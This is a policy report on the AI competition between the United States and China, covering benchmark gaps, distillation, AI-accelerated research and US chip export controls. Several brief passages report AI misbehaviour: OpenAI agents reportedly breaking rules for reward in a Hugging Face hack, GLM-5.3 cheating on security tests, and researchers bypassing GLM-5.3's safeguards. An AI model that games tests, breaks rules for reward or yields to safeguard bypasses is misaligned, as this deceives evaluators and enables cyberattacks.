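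The critics' best reply is that countries can compete in AI without racing to superintelligence. Transformer points out that Beijing has not pooled the country's compute for a state-led attempt at AGI. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which would be odd if it believed everything depended on winning. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having, but they would weigh it against the harms of unregulated AI, as governments do with medicines and power plants.

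Those harms have already begun. Rogoff (2026), in *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, treats that year's hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as a warning. Rendall and colleagues cite the same incident, which involved OpenAI's agents, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get reward. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the main race is between American companies, Congress could do much to slow it without waiting for China.

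## How far behind China is, and whether a lead lasts

In 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly three to seven months behind the best publicly available American ones, depending on the test. The American lead is probably larger if unreleased models are counted.

### The measured gaps

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. He used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

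This kind of figure varies a lot. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Moonshot had already been selling access to the model since 23 October, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and counting from that date would make the gap 52 days. A single release can also change the gap considerably. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a similar index, puts DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 almost ten months behind. DeepSeek's R1, released the next month, was 130 days behind by Raschka's count.

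Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into a single score. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between American and Chinese models in the first five months of 2026, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The individual scores are uncertain, and the ranges for China's Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) and GPT-5.5 (155 to 166) overlap.

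Strictly speaking, these comparisons are between open and closed models, not between China and the United States. But Chinese companies make the best open models, and Epoch AI scored the open model Kimi K2.6 slightly above Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max.

The gap is wider in cyber operations. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cyber benchmarks, on which the top open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports tests of an earlier version, GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The institute also tested it in a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2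 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The network had no active defenders, so neither result shows how the model would do against a well-protected target.

| Measured by | What the test covers | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, many benchmarks | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyberattacks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
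| Barry | Cyber benchmarks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### Hidden models and misleading scores

None of these figures counts models that a company keeps to itself or shares with a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Chinese companies hold models back too, so the public gap understates the American lead only if American companies wait longer. For example, if an American company releases a model four months after finishing it, and a Chinese company releases a comparable one after a month, a public gap of three months means an actual gap of six. American companies probably do wait longer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that some of them were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese laboratories pressed ahead. Nobody outside the companies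 knows how much this adds to the gap.

Benchmark scores can also make the follower look closer than it is. When the questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

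Developers also choose which scores to advertise. In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws, but Epoch AI's broader index puts it more than half a year behind. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 got some of its right answers by cheating when the security company Irregular tested it.

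Errors can also make China look further behind than it is. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

### How followers catch up

Repeating an advance takes fewer resources than making it first. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, and the model scored only two points lower less than six months later. Published research explains part of this, since anyone can read it. Staff also take unpublished knowledge with them when they change jobs. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent.

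Some of the knowledge is stolen. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. Those secrets would have helped a rival build computing systems. A rival that stole a model's parameters would have the model itself, which would immediately end the American lead on that model.

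American complaints are mostly about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This is much cheaper than learning to produce good answers by trial and error. But it doesn't reveal the stronger model's parameters, and it works only while a developer can keep querying that model.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025. DeepSeek responded in a paper in *Nature* that September. It denied training R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but conceded that the web pages in its training data included answers those models had written. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The White House made a similar accusation against Chinese organisations in April, which the Chinese government rejected.

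Anthropic's figures are evidence that the three companies collected answers, but they don't measure how much the companies gained from them. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges. *GLM-5.3*, from Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that Zhipu's progress is "really not a distillation story". Zhipu was not among the companies Anthropic named in February, and its GLM-5.3 model beat leading American models on some benchmarks, which would be hard to do by copying alone. Blocking distillation would probably slow some Chinese developers without stopping the best of them.

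### American companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. Companies gave similar reasons for using the models, saying they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough.

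On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive work, where a company gains little from having the best model.

The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. A company that runs a model on its own servers sends no data to the developer, and Beijing cannot switch the model off. The model could still contain flaws that its users have not found. Companies may also come to rely on new versions, which Beijing could withhold if it limits foreign access to its best models.

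American alternatives are weaker. Amazon published the parameters of its Ergo model on 1 December. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was the best American open-weight model but was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that switched from Kimi to Ergo would give up about that much progress.

### What could widen the gap

The most obvious American advantage is compute. Tao cites a CNBC report that reduced access to Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could widen the gap through 2027. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Tao that the gap "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are expensive. He thought China could still match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap enough for wide use.

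AI that speeds up AI research could matter more. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying this at Anthropic, where it reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it.

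The estimate is shaky. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. AI also improves most easily at well-defined tasks.

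Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, secrecy now helps it keep its lead.

Whether faster research widens the American lead depends on whether Chinese companies speed up too. Suppose American companies are three months ahead and both countries are moving at the same pace. If only the Americans double their pace, they make 24 months' worth of progress in the next year while the Chinese make 12, and the lead grows to 15 months' worth. If both double their pace, the lead is still three months' worth of progress at the old pace, but the Chinese can make it up in six weeks.

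So far the gap between public models looks more like the second case. If Anthropic has moved twice as fast since October 2025 and Chinese models are still only a few months behind, Chinese developers must have sped up too. They can also use AI for research, including their own models and any American ones they can access. But much of the speed-up METR measured may be due to models that Anthropic has not released, in which case its effects would appear late in public comparisons.

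### What would show that a short lead lasts

The clearest sign of a growing American lead would be a gap with Chinese models that kept widening on private tests through 2027, especially on long tasks such as AISI's network attack. A widening gap on public benchmarks would be weaker evidence, and a stable gap on them would not rule out a growing lead in unreleased models. Access like METR's would help if METR could compare several American companies over time and publish more of its findings.

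Revenue could also preserve a lead after the models have drawn level. *My bets on open models* argues that the long-run gap depends on economics, because companies need revenue from AI to pay for further investment. American companies earn far more than Chinese ones, and Interconnects argues that the best closed models stay ahead by making new and more valuable tasks possible. A lead of a few months can finance the next one if customers keep paying extra for those tasks, but not if they wait three months for a cheap Chinese model that does the same work.

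A lead in models would matter most if the leader could use it to do something the follower could not later undo. Cybersecurity is the best case to study. The partners that received Mythos Preview in April 2026 used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

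Finding a flaw first protects users only once they have installed the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The model could locate each flaw from its fix. The value of those five months therefore depends on how many of the 10,000 flaws developers had repaired, and how many users had installed the repairs, by the time anyone could download GLM-5.3.

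## How US export controls on AI chips work

The United States limits China's compute mainly through export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods to listed places or buyers, or require a license for it. Congress provided the legal basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and BIS, part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules. According to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the act allows the bureau to issue a final rule without first asking for public comments. The rules can therefore change quickly, and they have changed almost every year since October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that they have expanded over that time, "albeit in fits and starts".

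### Lists, licences and foreign factories

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Commerce Control List of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. One entry describes the AI chips it covers in technical terms, and another covers computers that contain them. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. For example, Nvidia can ship an H100 to a British university without a licence, but needs one to ship it to a Chinese university.

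BIS decides licence applications together with the departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under its published review policy, some applications face a presumption of denial, which means BIS will almost certainly refuse them, while officials judge others case by case on their merits. The review policy matters nearly as much as the licence requirement, because changing it lets BIS open or close a market without altering the control list.

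Other restrictions depend on the buyer. Suppliers may need a licence to sell even ordinary goods to a company on the Entity List, such as Huawei. Whether a licence is needed can also depend on what the exporter knows about how the buyer will use the goods. The law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking.

Many of the AI chips that TSMC makes never enter the United States, but American law reaches them through the foreign direct product rule. BIS claims authority over a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment came from such technology. Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC. TSMC's factories use American machines, so TSMC needs an American licence to deliver the chip, even if it never passes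 through an American company or port. BIS applied a version of this rule to Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips.

A separate rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a minimum share of controlled American parts, usually 25%. BIS sometimes lowers this minimum to zero, so a single such part brings a product under the rule.

The United States cannot inspect a Taiwanese factory at will. Foreign companies comply mainly because the Bureau of Industry and Security could cut them off from American tools, parts and customers. This threat works well against TSMC, which needs all three, but less well against a small trading company that can close and reopen under another name.

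### How the rules measure a chip

BIS issued the first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. According to Converge Digest's *Summary of New US Multilateral Controls*, BIS put advanced chips on the control list, required licences for goods going to Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories, and extended its authority over foreign-made items for those uses. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping such factories.

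Under these first rules, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS included communication speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence.

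Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, that exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 kept the H100's full speed on AI calculations. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which showed that good engineers could work around the slower connections.

In October 2023 BIS closed this gap. As Access Partnership's *Biden Administration expands semiconductor export restrictions* describes, it dropped communication speed from the definition. The rules now rely on two measures:

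- **Total processing performance (TPP)** is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation.
- **Performance density** is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with advanced processes.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so a count of operations alone would depend on which bit length the manufacturer chose to advertise. Multiplying the count by the bit length largely removes that difference.

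The October 2023 thresholds for data-centre chips were as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Licence, or advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Licence, or advance notice to BIS |

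An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 limit. It is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, at about 989 trillion operations a second, and 989 × 16 gives almost the same TPP. The H800 had the same TPP, so Nvidia could no longer sell it to China without a licence either.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay below the thresholds. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 296 × 8, or 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its silicon has the same area as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which exporting it would have required a licence or notice.

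The performance density limit stops companies from avoiding the TPP limit by selling many small, efficient chips for customers to combine. A chip with the H20's TPP needed more than 740 square millimetres of silicon to keep its performance density below 3.2. Nvidia met the limit by using a full-sized piece of silicon and disabling much of its processing power, which made the chip expensive for its speed.

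But neither measure includes memory speed. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and how fast it can do this often limits how fast the model can answer. The H20 can move 4,000 gigabytes a second to and from its memory, against 3,350 for a standard H100. So although the H20 was much worse than the H100 for training models, it could be better for running them.

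The October 2023 rules also required licences for AI chips going to dozens of other countries that might re-export them, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that the rules extended the controls on chipmaking tools to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes. BIS also added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List.

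From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company received them. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by buying chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, but it could still rent chips owned by a Malaysian company.

### Memory, tools and the AI Diffusion Rule

By late 2024 BIS was also trying to stop China from making its own AI chips. On 2 December it added 140 entities to the Entity List and put controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to Friedman and O'Casey (2024), *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. Huawei depends on foreign suppliers for this memory. The threshold was low enough to cover every type then in production, and the foreign direct product rule extended the controls to Samsung and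 SK Hynix.

The package also covered more types of chipmaking tools and created two new foreign direct product rules. One applies to certain foreign-made tools going to China. The other applies to goods for specially marked companies on the Entity List, chiefly chip factories and their suppliers. BIS exempted tools from more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. It did not exempt tools from South Korea, where chip companies depended on separate American permission for their factories in China.

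In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued two further rules. One made TSMC and other contract manufacturers check their customers more carefully, after TSMC had made processors that ended up in Huawei products by way of another Chinese designer. Manufacturers had to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise, for example because an approved company had designed it.

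The other was the AI Diffusion Rule, which put Israel in the second of three tiers. It would have required a licence for AI chips almost everywhere. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that BIS measured the national quotas for the middle tier in TPP. Each country could receive 790 million TPP over three years. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the limit was about 50,000 H100s.

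The AI Diffusion Rule would also have controlled AI models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, companies would have needed permission to export the parameters of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export controls. The same day, BIS warned exporters that they might need a licence if they knew their chips would be used to train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction.

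BIS promised to formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule but took 18 months to do so. Until then the rule remained in the regulations, and exporters had to work out which parts had replaced older requirements and which were new.

### The H20 ban and the H200 licences

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. BIS can impose such a requirement by letter, without publishing a rule, and had done so for the A100 and H100 in August 2022. The new requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or communication speed, which TPP does not measure. A letter binds only the company that receives it. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use.

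The administration reversed itself within three months. In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. AMD, its main American competitor, accepted the same terms for a similar chip. The legal basis for this arrangement was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The deal brought in little money because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

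In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 and the same TPP, which is nearly seven times the H20's. BIS implemented the decision through a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 and moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip just under the limits, as it did with the H20. The limits are slightly above the figures for AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as an example alongside the H200, and they exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

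| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Policy on sales to China from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Licences available since August 2025 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

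Exporters have to meet several conditions before BIS will review an application case by case:

- **Volume.** The total TPP of a product that goes to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total that has gone to customers in the United States.
- **American supply.** The exports may not delay any American order for the company's advanced chips or use factory capacity that American customers need.
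- **Testing.** An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm each shipment's specifications, though it may test a sample instead of every chip.
- **Users.** The chips may not go to military or intelligence users, and the buyer must have procedures to stop such users from renting them.
- **Disclosure.** The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and list any remote customers from China, Russia and six other places.

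BIS counts American sales from the day a product first went on the market, so the volume cap is looser than it sounds. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American customers since 2024, it could apply to send the equivalent of 500,000 to China. The cap would grow little after that, because American customers are moving to newer chips.

The user checks are harder to enforce. American officials can inspect a data centre in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation, so BIS relies largely on what the buyer tells the exporter. If a buyer rents out the chips, BIS also forbids it from passing on models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission, but BIS has no obvious way to detect violations.

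Trump dealt with payment separately from the rule, in a proclamation on 14 January that put a 25% tariff on imports of a narrow class of AI chips, including the H200. Imports for American data centres are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on chips on their way to China.

The tariff works because BIS requires the chips to be tested in the United States. Only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, so Nvidia can't ship H200s straight from Taiwan to China. The chips have to enter the United States first, and the government can tax them on entry. An import tariff also avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, at least in form.

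The January rule was inconsistent. A Chinese company's data centre in Shanghai could get H200s after case-by-case review, but BIS kept the presumption of denial for the same company's data centre in Malaysia. The Shanghai data centre would seem the greater risk if the aim was to keep AI chips out of Chinese control. The rule makes more sense as a way to sell a limited number of chips through a channel that Washington could supervise and tax. But Chinese companies ordered few of the chips, as Bessent said in November.

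### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Meanwhile, some exporters had begun to doubt whether they still needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to a different part of the regulations and merged it with a new worldwide licence requirement, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, they thought the older requirement might have lapsed too.

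On 31 May 2026 BIS published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to supply AI chips anywhere outside the United States to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. BIS added that "bona fide operators" of data centres could keep using chips they already had "until further notice". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS had neither defined a bona fide operator nor given a timetable.

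The guidance did not affect chip rentals. A Chinese company that rents chips over a network never receives them, and BIS had long held that such remote access was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Companies such as Megaspeed had since built data centres in South-East Asia to serve Chinese customers.

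BIS closed much of this gap with a rule issued in November 2026 (BIS, 2026). It filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and the rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies, even though BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

Press accounts also differed on where the rule applies. TechSpot's headline described blocking remote access in five countries, though its article added that data centres elsewhere would face restrictions too. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains two separate requirements, and the one on remote access applies worldwide.

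Under the remote-access requirement, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its AI chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives a "significant" volume of compute to companies from China or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence if it later starts to serve such customers. BIS will review applications case by case rather than reject them automatically.

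Morrison Foerster reports that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in one data centre, or across several that work as a unit. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. DeepSeek says that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which have the same TPP. A Chinese company could therefore train a similar model in about five months without crossing the threshold. V3 dates from December 2024, and a frontier model now takes far more compute. A company could also rent from several unconnected data centres, although training one large model across them would be slow and difficult.

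Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) thinks chips sent there are too likely to end up with Chinese users. Shipments to companies with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports them. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on chips.

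The remote-access requirement exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what shoppers and social media users see. This could help ByteDance, which needs enormous computing power to recommend videos on TikTok. But a data centre operator that relies on the exemption will have to know what its customer is running, because the customer could switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model.

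Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they will "face future export restrictions". BIS may have chosen this threat because it is unsure it can punish them for continuing a service it used to consider outside its authority. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's assertions about existing data centres "contestable".

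BIS still takes the view that renting out computing power is not an export. Instead, it controls the export or transfer of chips according to how their owner will use them. The rule therefore seems not to cover chips that never leave the United States, so a Chinese company might still be able to rent computing power from a data centre in Virginia. The US government can monitor that data centre more easily than one in Malaysia, but the computing power is just as useful to the customer.

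The November rule also made it harder for contract manufacturers to show that a Chinese designer's processor is not a restricted AI chip. It finally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model parameters. BIS kept the part that gives its foreign direct product rule for AI chips worldwide scope, so it can still claim authority over foreign-made AI chips in countries where it does not currently require a licence.

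### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools

The United States makes many chipmaking tools but no leading lithography machines. Chip factories rely on the Dutch company ASML for those and, for less advanced work, on Nikon and Canon in Japan. American controls on China's chip factories would achieve much less if the Dutch and Japanese governments did not cooperate.

The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. Deciding what to do about immersion machines, the best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) type, was harder. These machines put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. A factory can use them to make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes, although this costs more and produces more faulty chips. SMIC has made processors for Huawei this way.

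The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023, after months of American pressure. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. The Netherlands began requiring them in September for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, starting with the NXT:2000i. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China in its rules, so both could present the controls as ordinary security policy.

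Two slightly older immersion machines, the 1970i and 1980i, remained outside the Dutch rules. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over shipments of them to advanced Chinese factories because they contained some American parts. The Dutch government disliked having Washington decide what a Dutch company could sell. In September 2024 it began requiring its own export licenses for both models, and in April 2025 it extended the requirement to some measuring and inspection equipment.

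The allied controls are still narrower than the American ones, because the Dutch and Japanese governments mostly require licenses to export particular types of machine. BIS also restricts sales of other equipment to advanced Chinese factories and limits the help that Americans can give those factories. An American toolmaker can therefore lose a sale that a Japanese competitor is free to make, which gives American companies a reason to lobby for stricter allied rules or looser American ones.

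### Bills in Congress

BIS can undo its rules as easily as it makes them, as it did with the H20 and H200 chips. Many members of Congress want to put stricter controls into law, which a president could not reverse alone. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes growing anger at Nvidia in both parties and reports that many Republicans now support tighter controls.

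The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to control remote use of restricted technology. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The November rule has made the act less urgent, but the act would still give that rule a firmer legal basis and let BIS control access to chips inside the United States.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in the same month, would treat sales of advanced AI chips to China somewhat like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before licensing a sale, and Congress could vote to block it. This would limit the president's freedom to offer chips in trade talks with Beijing.

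The Chip Security Act is meant to show where chips go after they are exported. The version that the same committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism that could reveal illegal diversion of exported AI chips. The department could choose the method, such as having the chip respond to signals that help establish its location, or sending auditors to the buyer's site.

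In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who writes as a non-expert, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits. A smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can put the missing chips back for the day, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait, given how fast AI is improving. The department could fix both problems itself, since the bill allows it to move faster and does not forbid surprise visits.

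Supporters are trying to attach chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. A similar attempt failed in 2025, when negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before Chinese ones. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions of the new bill.

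On 3 December, Tim Scott signalled for the first time that he backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott is the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. By 6 December, negotiators had still not published the final text of the defence bill.

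## Whether the controls have slowed China

American export controls have almost certainly left China with fewer and worse AI chips than it would otherwise have. It is much less clear whether they have slowed China's model development, because the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American models, and Chinese companies have obtained a lot of compute that the controls were supposed to deny them.

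### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's compute differ mainly in what they count. Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% of the world total excludes smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates the total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million, according to Epoch AI.

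The controls may not be the cause of China's small share, since American companies also spend far more. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, cites an estimate that they invested about ten times as much in data centres in 2025 as Chinese companies. But the controls can also reduce Chinese spending by limiting the chips that companies can buy. Tencent, for example, spent less than it had planned in 2025 and blamed the supply of AI chips.

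Chinese developers have complained of shortages too. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute. A month later Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute and left little for research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20%.

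### What Huawei and SMIC can make

The controls' effect is easiest to see in the chips China makes for itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the combined computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's own output that year. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

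Particular controls limit both the quality and the quantity of Huawei's chips. Without EUV machines, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC does with the process that Nvidia is adopting. Huawei could compensate by using bigger pieces of silicon, but these are more likely to contain a defect, and it made them smaller for the 950. The quantity depends on high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese suppliers can provide enough for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Half of the total will use a slower kind of memory, and most of the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

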